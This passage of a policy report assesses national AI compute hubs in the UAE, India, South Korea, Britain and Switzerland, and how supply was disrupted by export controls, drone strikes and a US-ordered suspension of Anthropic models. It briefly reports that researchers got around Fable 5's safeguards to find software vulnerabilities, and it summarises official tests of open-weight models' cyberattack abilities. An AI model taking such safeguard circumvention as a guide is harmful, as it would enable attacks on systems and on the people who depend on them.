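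Neither choice changes the leader's position much, but its rivals would sell $32.5 billion of chips instead of $26.2 billion. That is 24 percent more, and the extra revenue could pay for a better next generation of chips. Subsidies can strengthen firms that are already ahead, as some of the cluster programmes did, but a government that wants more competition can choose its suppliers accordingly.

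Few governments have done so, and the usual reason is practical. Marc Einstein, an analyst at Counterpoint, told Park that national developers stay with Nvidia because of CUDA, the software that most AI programmers already use. South Korea has some of the most visible exceptions. The startup Moreh and its subsidiary Motif have built models on AMD chips, and the Korean chip maker Rebellions is working with SK Telecom to win more of the inference market.

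A government that buys from a smaller rival of Nvidia will probably get a slower or less convenient machine, and its researchers will spend time moving code instead of doing their own work. Some of them would also learn how AI software works on more than one company's chips. That skill, which none of these inventories would record, would help the country if Nvidia's next delivery were late or Washington blocked it.

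## Country cases: the UAE, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom

Inventories list projects and suppliers, but they don't show what a country got for its money. The four countries in this section have spent theirs in very different ways. The UAE is building a campus for foreign tenants, and India subsidises time on chips that private companies own. South Korea runs a contest between model developers. Britain pays for university supercomputers, while private companies build in its growth zones. For each country, the questions are who pays, who runs the machines, who uses them, which models and trained people the country now has, and what it would keep if its foreign partners left.

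### The UAE: a campus that came after the models

Nearly everything the UAE does in AI compute involves G42. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser and the president's brother, controls the company, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The report puts the cost of Stargate UAE, the one-gigawatt first phase of a planned five-gigawatt campus, at $30 billion. That is about a fifth of the $148 billion that Joshi cites as an estimate of all Emirati AI investment at home and abroad since the start of 2024.

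Construction began in 2025, and the first 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026. Telecompaper reported that engineers were only starting to test the two finished buildings in early December, so this capacity was not yet running. G42's data-centre subsidiary, Khazna, is also about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt site in the emirate of Ajman, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026). The other four gigawatts of the campus are only planned.

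OpenAI and Oracle will operate Stargate UAE, and OpenAI will be its main tenant. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Emiratis would learn much less from using American models in this way than from training their own.

G42 may still get substantial computing power. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a draft agreement with Washington would let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. If the same split applied to the first 200 megawatts, which could power roughly 100,000 to 200,000 accelerators, G42 would have 20,000 to 40,000, compared with about 5,400 in Isambard-AI, Britain's largest public AI supercomputer. A country can therefore reserve four-fifths of a very large hub for foreign companies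 and still have more chips of its own than most governments do.

The UAE produced three families of open-weight models before any of this capacity existed. Falcon comes from the Technology Innovation Institute, a state research institute in Abu Dhabi, although Joshi credits it to G42. The institute trained the largest early version of Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, on Amazon's cloud in 2023. G42, Cerebras and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) released Jais, an Arabic and English model, that year. They trained it on a machine that G42 paid for and Cerebras hosted in California.

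The third family, K2, comes from MBZUAI, a graduate university that the UAE founded in 2019. K2 Think, which the university released with G42 in 2025, was built on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For its successor in early 2026, the university started from a model it had trained itself. A government should want this kind of progress, because the university replaced a foreign component with its own.

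The campus cannot have caused any of these achievements, which depended on money, a university and rented or jointly owned machines abroad. They are evidence against the claim that a country needs a huge domestic site before it can train models. The campus may help the same teams train larger models later.

G42's business abroad is better evidence of its own abilities than the campus is. Joshi cites reports that G42 is setting up a network of AI facilities that it builds, owns and operates for national governments. In October 2026 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, described AI services as a possible Emirati export, according to EconoTimes. A government that pays G42 to run a cluster is trusting G42's staff to do it. But the business depends on American chips, and therefore on Washington continuing to let G42 buy them and place them in other countries. G42's customers would depend on both Abu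 Dhabi and Washington.

If its American partners left now, the UAE would keep the buildings, the power supply, the model weights and G42's own engineers. It would lose the operators of its largest cluster, its main tenant and its supply of new chips. MBZUAI recruits much of its faculty and many of its students from abroad, and they might also leave in a crisis serious enough to drive out the companies.

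### India: many chips, few users

In India's scheme, private companies buy the chips and bid an hourly price for each type. The government lists the winning bidders on a portal where users apply for computing time, and its subsidy usually covers around 40 percent of the bill. The suppliers include Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and the data-centre company Yotta, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). So Indian companies own and run most of the machines, although every chip is American.

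Officials usually quote the number of chips that suppliers have promised. The number in use is much smaller.

| Stage | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Original target, March 2024 | 10,000 |
| Promised by suppliers, March 2026 | 38,231 |
| Committed, according to a letter from IndiaAI to its suppliers | 33,099 |
| Assigned to approved users, according to the same letter | 12,638 |
| Actually in use, according to the same letter | 7,418 |

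The target comes from PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem* and the March 2026 figure from Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). The Economic Times reported the letter, and veda.ng, a personal website that compiles official answers about the mission, relays its figures. The letter's figures agree with Telecom Live's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026), which reported that users occupied only a fifth of the chips and blamed slow deployment, slow allocation and users' lack of money. The subsidy is large but covers only part of the price, so it doesn't help startups that cannot pay the rest.

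Outlook Business reported at an earlier stage that only about 17,400 of 34,300 contracted chips were installed, and that users faced a "supply crunch". Chips can sit idle during a shortage if a team that needs a thousand linked chips for months finds them spread across suppliers or already promised to others. Technology executives interviewed for *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026) described this kind of problem. Abhijeet Kate, a consultant, said that a seven-day limit on leases made it risky to adapt models, because a run might not finish in time. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads the research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, said that much of the hardware suited inference better than frontier training, and that running machines reliably was harder than buying them.

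By October 2026 a senior official was telling Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". The government had agreed that suppliers could sell spare capacity to customers anywhere in the world at commercial prices. It had also changed the terms for the next 10,000 chips and would buy five years of time on them in advance. This moves the risk of idle machines from the companies to taxpayers. Ten thousand chips running for five years provide

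10,000 × 8,760 × 5 = 438 million GPU-hours.

The official gave example prices of ₹57 an hour for an Intel chip and ₹168 for an AMD one. At those prices, and at about 94 rupees to the dollar, the purchase would cost between $266 million and $783 million before users paid anything back. The mission's five-year budget is about $1.1 billion.

By February 2026, the agency that runs the mission had received about $43 million of that money, or 3.9 percent, according to veda.ng. *India AI Mission* (2026), by the Bengaluru think tank Takshashila Institution, shows that the government cut its spending estimate for the 2025–26 financial year from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore, about $212 million to $85 million. The Indian state has so far spent far less on compute than the chip counts suggest, because private companies paid for the hardware.

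#### Who gets the subsidy

Most of India's subsidy has gone to a few model developers. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, cite an analysis by the news site ThePrint of 304 approvals, in which 16 approvals for model developers accounted for 83 percent of the $135 million or so that the government had committed by early October 2026. Government departments and state-owned companies got 12.5 percent. Researchers, students and fellows got 0.8 percent, or about $1 million, and one award was worth ₹18, less than 20 US cents.

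Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India defended concentration to Singh, arguing that frontier models benefit from scale and that spreading resources thinly would produce nothing competitive. That is a reasonable argument for funding model developers, but not for giving researchers so little, when doubling their share would have cost another $1 million. In theory, people should also learn the most from a hub through research access.

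Through its other training programmes, the mission aims to support more than 8,000 undergraduates, 5,000 postgraduates and 500 doctoral students, according to veda.ng, and it had 27 data and AI laboratories open. These targets and enrolments don't show how many of the students can do advanced work or how many will stay in India.

#### What India has built

According to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), the government told parliament in August that it had chosen 20 model proposals and approved 237 projects for 9.3 million subsidised GPU-hours. By then, Sarvam AI, the best-known developer, had released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. BharatGen, a publicly funded consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, had released several multilingual models. In June, Joshi wrote that public bodies were deploying Sarvam's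 model in education and in health care, where rural patients could use it to book appointments and consult doctors over WhatsApp.

The 9.3 million hours probably leave out the biggest users. According to veda.ng, press reports put Sarvam's allocation at 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, which comes to 17.9 million GPU-hours for one company. The bill was ₹246.71 crore (about $26 million), of which the government paid 40 percent. The full bill works out to ₹138 per GPU-hour, close to the rates suppliers bid for these chips, so the reported figures for Sarvam are at least consistent with one another. The ₹65 an hour that officials often advertise applies to weaker chips.

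Dhruvaraj (2026), in *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?*, reports that Sarvam trained its models from scratch in India. This is good evidence that the subsidy helped domestic engineers practise a scarce skill. It is less clear how much of this would have happened without the subsidy. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* describes a $300 million private funding round that valued Sarvam at $1.5 billion. A company with that backing could have paid a $26 million bill itself, although the subsidy may have helped it attract those investors by letting it show what it could do. The state will receive convertible instruments that could become a stake of 1 to 2 percent, so taxpayers would share in any success.

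In November 2026 Sarvam said it would also sell access to other developers' open-weight models, including Chinese ones. Critics asked whether a company that had taken public money to build Indian models should do this. The government found no misuse of its support, and Sarvam said the commercial service ran on privately financed chips, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala. Sarvam's decision suggests that many Indian customers want something its own models don't yet offer. It may also indicate lasting capability, because a company that can host anyone's model on its own chips is hard to cut off from AI altogether.

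Sahdev (2026) argues in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* that the government should have funded data instead, because computing gets cheaper every year without public help, while nobody else will pay to record and clean text and speech in hundreds of Indian languages. The case for funding what others won't is strong. A compute subsidy mostly gives people access sooner, and a language dataset lasts longer than a chip. But people need compute to learn to train models, and waiting for cheaper chips would have delayed that learning.

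#### An Emirati machine in India

In February 2026, G42 and Cerebras agreed to set up a supercomputer in India, with MBZUAI as a third partner. It is meant to reach 8 exaflops, or eight billion billion simple calculations a second. That would take 64 of Cerebras's current systems, which the company rates at 125 petaflops each.

India gets more from this deal than a pure customer would, since it doesn't have to raise the capital and the chips don't come from Nvidia. But India's rules about where data is stored don't determine who can switch the machine off. If G42 owns and operates it, as it does in the network of facilities that Joshi describes, India will be hosting a foreign operator with American equipment. The Indian government has separately ordered a machine of about 1.1 exaflops, which it will own, for a state data centre in Delhi. It is much smaller, but Indian staff could keep running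 it whatever Abu Dhabi decided.

If all its foreign partners left, India would still have thousands of working chips held by domestic companies, along with the chips' operators, several model teams and the model weights. Most of the chips would be obsolete within about five years, and India has no domestic accelerator to replace them. Its chip programme has approved 12 semiconductor projects, three of which have started commercial production, but these don't bring India close to making a competitive accelerator.

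### South Korea: a contest between model developers

South Korea's government is funding competing teams to build Korean foundation models. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five, led by the internet company Naver, SK Telecom, LG's AI laboratory, the AI unit of the games company NCSoft, and the startup Upstage. The ministry planned to test the models every six months and stop supporting the weakest teams until about two remained.

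Naver and NCSoft's unit were eliminated in the first round, in January 2026. Naver's model had scored well enough, but the ministry decided that its image-processing component, which used weights from Alibaba's Qwen, broke the requirement to build the model independently. A month later the ministry admitted Motif, the startup that builds models on AMD chips, as a fourth team.

Few governments have enforced a rule like this. It penalized Naver for saving time, as most developers would, even though its engineers could presumably have trained the component themselves. The benefit is that the public can tell what the remaining teams can do. When another country announces a "national model", it is often hard to find out how much of it came from Meta or Alibaba.

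SK Telecom's entry, A.X K1, shows how much a domestic company can now do with a modest cluster. According to CNAS, the company trained the 519-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Pretraining took about 73 days, first on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips and later on 1,536, which comes to between 1.8 million and 2.7 million GPU-hours. At $2 to $3 per GPU-hour, renting the chips for that run would have cost roughly $4 million to $8 million, before staff, data and failed experiments.

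The number of parameters makes the model sound costlier than it was. A.X K1 is a "mixture of experts", which means that only part of the model, about 33 billion parameters, works on any one token. Each of those parameters needs about two arithmetic operations when the model makes a prediction and four more when training corrects it. A rough estimate of the computation is therefore

6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × (33 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

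The research group Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 250 times as many as SK Telecom's model. Frontier developers have advanced since then. SK Telecom's engineers have shown that they can train a large, complicated model, but that is not the same as keeping pace with the frontier.

SK Telecom bought its own chips for the project, according to CNAS, while the government contributed grants whose total it has not disclosed. So the best-documented result of the Korean programme did not come from a state-built hub. The contest probably pushed the company to train a model from scratch rather than adapt another developer's, and it brought in partners such as Seoul National University and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. But SK Telecom was already capable, having released a model adapted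 from Qwen and a 34-billion-parameter model it had trained itself earlier in 2025.

A.X K1 is also an open-weight model, and its licence allows commercial use, so other Korean companies can build products on it.

The government is adding hardware as well. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea with more than 260,000 GPUs, about 50,000 of them for public use and most of the rest for Samsung, SK, Hyundai and Naver. A group led by Samsung's IT subsidiary is to build a national computing centre in the south-west with 15,000 advanced chips by 2028. Some tenants will be foreign, including Amazon, which is working with SK on a 100-megawatt AI data centre in Ulsan. But Korean companies will own and run much more of the new capacity than Emirati companies will at Stargate UAE.

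South Korea also has companies that design accelerators. Rebellions, a member of SK Telecom's consortium, and FuriosaAI make chips for inference, and LG has adopted Furiosa's. Neither chip designer has a product that competes with Nvidia's for training large models. A.X K1 ran on Nvidia hardware, even though a Korean chip designer was a partner in the project. Domestic chips could keep Korean services running after a cut-off, but they could not yet train the next large model.

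South Korea would be in a stronger position than the other three countries if its foreign partners left. Its telecoms and internet companies run their own clusters, several teams can train models, and its chip designers could supply chips for some inference. Samsung and SK Hynix also make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, which Nvidia's accelerators need, so Nvidia has good reason not to cut the country off. These strengths come mostly from forty years of semiconductor manufacturing and from large companies that already employed engineers, and very little from the current AI programme.

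### The United Kingdom: public science and private zones

Britain has two compute policies. The public one has produced Isambard-AI, which cost £225 million and opened in full in July 2025. The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise built the system, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, and the University of Bristol operates it. Its users, who don't pay for their time, include academic teams, startups and the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

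Running all year, the machine provides

5,448 × 8,760 ≈ 48 million GPU-hours,

which is enough for about 18 to 27 training runs the size of SK Telecom's. No programme would spend all its time that way, since hundreds of smaller projects also want a share. But it means that Britain has had the hardware to train a serious national model since 2025. If it lacks one, the reason is money for staff and data, or the decision to spread the machine's time across science.

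In January 2025 the UK government accepted a recommendation to expand public AI compute at least twentyfold by 2030. Its plan the following July set the target at 420 AI exaflops, a measure that counts low-precision calculations, up from about 21. Reaching the target would take about 109,000 of the chips used in Isambard, though the real number should be much smaller because newer chips each do more work. The plan allocated more than £1 billion to the expansion. In January 2026 the government said a £36 million machine with AMD chips would make the University of Cambridge's AI computing six times as powerful. Buying from AMD slightly reduces reliance on Nvidia, though both companies are American.

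Britain's target of a twentyfold increase in public compute over five years implies growth of about 82 percent a year. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training leading models at least doubles each year, and the computing power used grows faster than cost because chips improve. Britain's public compute could therefore hit its target and still be further from the frontier in 2030 than it was in 2025. This matters a great deal to anyone who hopes that public machines will let Britain train a rival to the American systems, but little to researchers who study small models or proteins.

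The government gave the Sovereign AI Unit up to £500 million to back British AI companies and help them get computing power and data. The unit resembles an investment fund more than a hub, and it could make promising British companies less likely to sell themselves to American ones, as they often do. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and DeepMind's London laboratory still employs many of the country's best AI researchers. If Google closed the laboratory, their skills would mostly stay in Britain, provided an employer there could afford to hire them.

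The government has also promised a national open-weight model for late 2026. If a domestic team trains it from scratch on Isambard-AI and publishes its methods, that would be the clearest sign so far that public compute has built lasting expertise in Britain. A model adapted from American or Chinese weights could be just as useful to a hospital, but it would be weaker evidence of that expertise because adapting a model is a much more common skill.

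Britain seeks private investment in computing through its AI Growth Zones, where most builders and intended tenants are foreign. The American investment firm Blackstone is backing a £10 billion data-centre plan at Blyth, in the north-east zone. CoreWeave, an American cloud company, is to occupy a site in the Lanarkshire zone, working with the Scottish operator DataVita. OpenAI planned to use another site in the north-east, which the British company Nscale would operate, but OpenAI has shelved its British Stargate project.

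That cancellation cost the government little, because the state buys no machines in these zones and a site with power can find another tenant. If the government had bought the chips for OpenAI, it would have been left with them. But British users have no claim to capacity in a private data centre unless a contract gives them one. The zones may bring construction work and local tax revenue, as in Virginia, while most of the teaching happens at Isambard-AI, which has a much smaller budget.

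If foreign partners left, Bristol's staff could keep Isambard-AI running until its parts wore out. The growth zones would have buildings and power connections but few operators of their own. Britain would still have an unusually deep pool of researchers but no domestic supplier of large accelerators, and the government would have to decide quickly whether to employ those researchers itself.

### Switzerland's cheaper route

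Switzerland shows that a country can train a useful model without a new hub or a national champion. The federal universities in Zurich and Lausanne and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens from more than a thousand languages, and published the weights, the training methods and the means to reconstruct the data. The larger version took about 6 million GPU-hours on up to 4,096 Nvidia chips in Alps, a supercomputer that the centre already ran for science. Renting that time at $2 to $3 an hour would cost $12 million to $18 million. By the method used to estimate A.X K1's training compute, the larger version took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times as many as the Korean model, although it has less than a seventh of the parameters. The canton of Ticino has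 built a translation tool on Apertus, which is a small result, but Swiss staff worked on every stage from the public supercomputer to the public service. Apertus was cheap largely because the centre already had the machine and the staff, having run national supercomputers for more than thirty years. A country without such staff should not expect to copy the result for $18 million.

### Comparing the cases

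| | UAE | India | South Korea | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | State-linked Emirati capital | Private companies buy chips, and the state subsidises their use | Companies buy many of the chips, and the state adds grants and a computing centre | The state for supercomputers, private investors for the zones |
| Who operates | OpenAI and Oracle at Stargate UAE | Mostly Indian companies | Mostly Korean companies | Universities for public machines, private firms in the zones |
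| Main users | OpenAI, with a share for G42 | Model developers | Model developers and large companies | Researchers on public machines, foreign tenants in the zones |
| Models | Falcon, Jais and K2, all begun before the campus | Sarvam's and BharatGen's | A.X K1 and its rivals | National model due in late 2026 |
| Best asset if partners left | Power, capital and G42's staff | Domestic operators and model teams | Companies that run clusters, train models and make memory | Researchers and university operators |
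| Worst gap | Operators for the largest site | Replacement chips | Chips for training | Domestic operators in the zones |

The size of a hub has had little to do with whether a country can train its own models. If Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts hold 100,000 chips, they will provide 2.4 million GPU-hours a day. At that rate, SK Telecom's whole pretraining run would take about one day and Apertus would take two and a half. Models of this kind need a few thousand chips for a few months, so a gigawatt campus makes sense only for frontier training or for serving enormous numbers of users, and foreign tenants do most of both.

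The teams that trained these models existed before the current programmes, or grew out of organisations that did. SK Telecom had trained earlier models, the Swiss centre had run supercomputers for decades, and the Emirati institutes hired experienced researchers. Sarvam, the closest to an exception, was only two years old when the mission selected it, but its founders had already worked on Indian-language AI. This pattern is consistent with the theory of absorptive capacity and with the evidence from science parks, where firms that did their own research gained most.

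India also had the largest known gap between chips promised and chips used, and the least established base of companies ready to train models relative to the size of its scheme. The supply of chips has outpaced the number of people able to use them, which strengthens the case for funding support engineers and small allocations before adding more chips.

The four countries differ more in who operates their compute than in who supplies their chips. Nvidia is important to all of them, and the alternatives in these programmes, from AMD, Intel and Cerebras, are also American. But Indian, Korean and British staff run much of their countries' public or subsidised capacity, while two American companies will run the flagship Emirati site. If Washington blocked chip sales, all four would face the same slow decline as their chips aged, but the UAE would be hurt soonest if an American operator withdrew.

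### Limits of the comparison

These four countries are not a fair sample. They have money, large markets or strong universities, and their projects are prominent enough for journalists to follow. Countries that announced a hub and got nothing from it are much harder to study. Including Malaysia and Pakistan, where announced projects have run into trouble unusually often, might make hubs look much worse.

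The four countries also differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why one does better than another. South Korea may do better than India because it used a contest, is richer, makes memory chips, or had telecoms companies with cash to spend on GPUs. A comparison within one country would be more informative. For example, India's government chose 20 model proposals, and it could track the teams it turned down to see how many trained a model anyway.

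None of the four countries has lost its main chip supplier or the operator of its largest site, so nobody has tested what capability would remain if one did. The judgements above rest on who owns and runs the machines today. A company that looks self-sufficient may still rely on a supplier's engineers for urgent support. Model counts are also a weak measure, since a country can release a dozen models that hardly anyone uses.

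A single case can disprove a sweeping claim. A.X K1 and Apertus show that a company or university can train a large model on foreign chips, with its own engineers and without a gigawatt campus, so imported hardware does not always prevent domestic expertise. India's idle processors show that cheap compute does not guarantee that people will use it. The Emirati models were trained partly in California, which makes it hard to argue that people can learn only from machines in their own country.

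## What happened when access was withdrawn or attacked

No country has yet lost all its foreign AI suppliers at once, but several have had part of their supply disrupted. American rules have limited which chips hubs can buy. Iranian drones damaged Amazon data centres in the Gulf in March 2026, and a US government order that June took two of the world's most capable models offline for 18 days. These disruptions affected chips, data centres and models respectively, so a hub that protects a country from one may not protect it from another.

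### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend computer systems. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either version, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

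Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirmed that its other models would stay available. But Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had already built the new models into their operations and had to stop mid-task. Customers who used the models through the big cloud platforms also lost access, because the order applied to Anthropic wherever the models ran.

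The two sides disagree about whether the order was necessary. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities.

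Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with an extra safety filter. By then, Anthropic had also promised US officials earlier access to future models.

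#### How an export rule reached a chatbot

US export law lets the Commerce Department require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. Showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as an export. The department normally publishes a rule and asks for comments, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter that takes effect at once. It has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

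Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on two powers, one over emerging technologies essential to national security and the other over items that foreign military intelligence might obtain. Treating use of a model over the internet as an export was new. The department's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to change that. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

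The legal question matters for hubs because a broad reading would cover many American AI services, including those that foreign governments buy for their own ministries.

#### Why a domestic data centre would not have helped

A French hospital with its own data centre would still have lost access to Fable 5. The model runs on servers that users reach over the internet, and Anthropic has never released the weights, so the hospital could not have run it on its own processors. Hosting a copy in France would not have helped either, because the licence requirement depended on the user's nationality, not the server's location. A French operator would have had to switch the model off or break its contract with Anthropic, and perhaps American law.

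The hospital needed a second model to switch to, and in June it could easily have used an older Anthropic model or one from a rival company without owning any chips. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations can have come to rely on it. The episode therefore showed that Washington can withdraw a model overnight, but it was only a mild test of how well other countries would cope.

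#### What governments did next

In response, Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity that someone else can unplug, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing with countries such as Canada and Singapore, according to Nolan (2026) in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Chandler (2026) reported in *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* that Britain and the EU lobbied for exemptions.

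It is harder to find a policy that the suspension caused. The European Commission proposed its law to triple the EU's data-centre capacity on 3 June, nine days before the letter. Britain's Sovereign AI fund and Canada's plans both date from April, according to Global Government Forum's *Governments of UK and Canada announce plans to secure AI sovereignty* (2026). The suspension may have made these programmes more popular, but tripling data-centre capacity would not have restored access to Fable 5.

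In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis disputes the claim that Washington aimed a "kill switch" at Europe. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everybody, and Americans lost it too. Officials used export law, which can only restrict foreigners, because it was the quickest tool available. This is persuasive about motive, but a hospital abroad loses the model whatever the motive.

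### Chips that arrive late

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and has tightened the rules several times. In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration extended the licence requirement to the whole world. Under its "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", 18 close allies could buy fairly freely, countries under arms embargoes could buy almost nothing, and everyone else faced a cap on imported computing power. Companies were generally due to comply from 15 May 2025, according to JD Supra, but the Trump administration withdrew the framework that month, before its main obligations took effect, and did not replace it.

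Washington has since decided on big orders case by case. This has suited the UAE, which accepted limits on its cooperation with China to secure its draft agreement on Nvidia chips. A published cap would have allowed it fewer chips, but it could have planned around that number for years. Under case-by-case licensing, a host country's next order depends on its relations with the US administration at the time. Poorer countries with less to offer may wait longest. Export controls delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, among other projects.

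A late delivery does little immediate harm to a hub that already has chips. The hypothetical 100-megawatt hub from the theory section has 60,000 accelerators due for replacement after five years. If Washington held up the new ones for 18 months, the old chips would keep working and no service would stop. But if the new chips could do three times as much work for the same electricity, the hub would be doing a third of the work it could have done, for the same power bill of about $53 million a year. Its foreign tenants, who use 70 percent of the capacity, can rent newer chips in another country, so the hub could lose most of its income.

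Domestic researchers would be better off than the tenants' departure suggests. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Over 18 months, the computing needed falls to

0.5^(18/8) ≈ 0.21,

or about a fifth. A university team could therefore train a model on the old chips that would have been out of its reach when the delay began. It would still be further from the frontier, because the leading companies use the same better methods on far more chips.

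A delay before the first delivery is much worse. Each year, the hypothetical hub's empty building would lose $80 million in value and its 150 staff would cost $15 million, while nobody learned to run a cluster. This is a good reason to start with a small machine, which needs fewer chips and is probably easier to license.

China has had the longest experience of restricted chips. According to *Dependence Day*, a note from the French advisory council Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released an open model close to the best American ones in January 2025, despite more than two years of controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that more efficient algorithms, poor enforcement and a growing grey market have weakened the controls. China also had thousands of AI researchers and its own chip designers before the controls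 began. Hardly any other host country has these, and a government that needs Nvidia's support and further US export licences can hardly fill its national hub with smuggled chips.

### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

In early March 2026, during the American and Israeli war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon cloud facilities in the UAE. Another landed near a site in Bahrain, damaging it and disrupting its power, which slowed the recovery. According to Atalan's *The Gulf's AI Strategy Needs Resiliency*, a strike in April damaged Amazon's Bahrain operation again. Data centres normally have backup power, spare internet connections and security against intruders, but these were not designed to withstand an air attack.

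American ownership may have made the sites more likely to be attacked, since Iran described American-linked technology companies in the region as legitimate targets. But Iran also threatened G42's planned data centre, so local ownership would not have kept a hub safe.

Capacity elsewhere kept customers running. Amazon and Microsoft looked at moving work from the Gulf to India and Singapore, and Indian data-centre companies received inquiries for up to 500 megawatts within a couple of weeks. These show where customers wanted to move, though inquiries often come to nothing. Moving would have been harder for a government that requires its data to stay in the country, which is a common reason for building a hub. Atalan recommends that Gulf states agree on shared rules for classifying data, so that one could host another's services in an emergency, and that they keep backup capacity farther away.

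Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that the attacks did not discourage investment, because the Gulf still has cheap energy, long-term state funding and a good location between Europe, Africa and South Asia. The UAE's ambassador in Washington said in May that the country was "not hedging". But governments rarely admit that an attack has frightened them, and the later report that planners want to split the Abu Dhabi campus into smaller sites suggests more caution than the ambassador expressed.

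Soliman also thinks that air defences can protect data centres. By 6 May Iran had launched 5,208 drones, and 253 of them, or about 5 percent, hit something. That is a good record for a country but a less comforting one for a campus. If 20 drones fly at one site and defences stop each with a probability of 95 percent, independently of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

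One drone would probably not destroy a gigawatt campus, but it could hit a substation or cooling plant that the whole campus needs. Five sites of 200 megawatts would offer more targets, but an attack that disabled one would leave four working. They would also cost more to build and guard, and would be less suitable for training very large models.

### Open-weight models as a hedge

The most commonly proposed safeguard is to download open-weight models and run them on domestic machines, where no foreign government can switch them off.

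#### The gap in capability

Models that anyone can download have improved quickly. In July 2026 the British and American governments' AI testing institutes assessed Kimi K3, Moonshot's 2.8-trillion-parameter model. On a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, it reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts. Leading American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the strongest completed the attack six or seven times in ten. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller gap.

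The institutes also tested whether Kimi K3 could turn 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. It scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. It never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses, while the best models with private weights did so on about 20 of the flaws. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the gap on cyber tasks remained material. The gap hardly matters for a tax office's document search, but it could matter a great deal to a team defending a power grid against attackers who use the newest models.

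#### Reliance on new releases

A stored copy of an open-weight model works indefinitely but doesn't improve, so the country needs a new one within a year or two. Nearly all the strongest open-weight models now come from a few Chinese companies, and any of them can stop publishing. Beijing could also restrict releases, for example after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. In July, Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn that a country's backup could depend on the same government as the service it was meant to replace. They advise governments to keep lawful copies of the weights, and machines to run them, rather than rely on a download site.

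#### The chips underneath

A hedge of this kind needs far fewer chips than a hub for foreign tenants. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model take up 2,800 gigabytes. An Nvidia H200 holds 141 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least

2,800 / 141 ≈ 20 chips,

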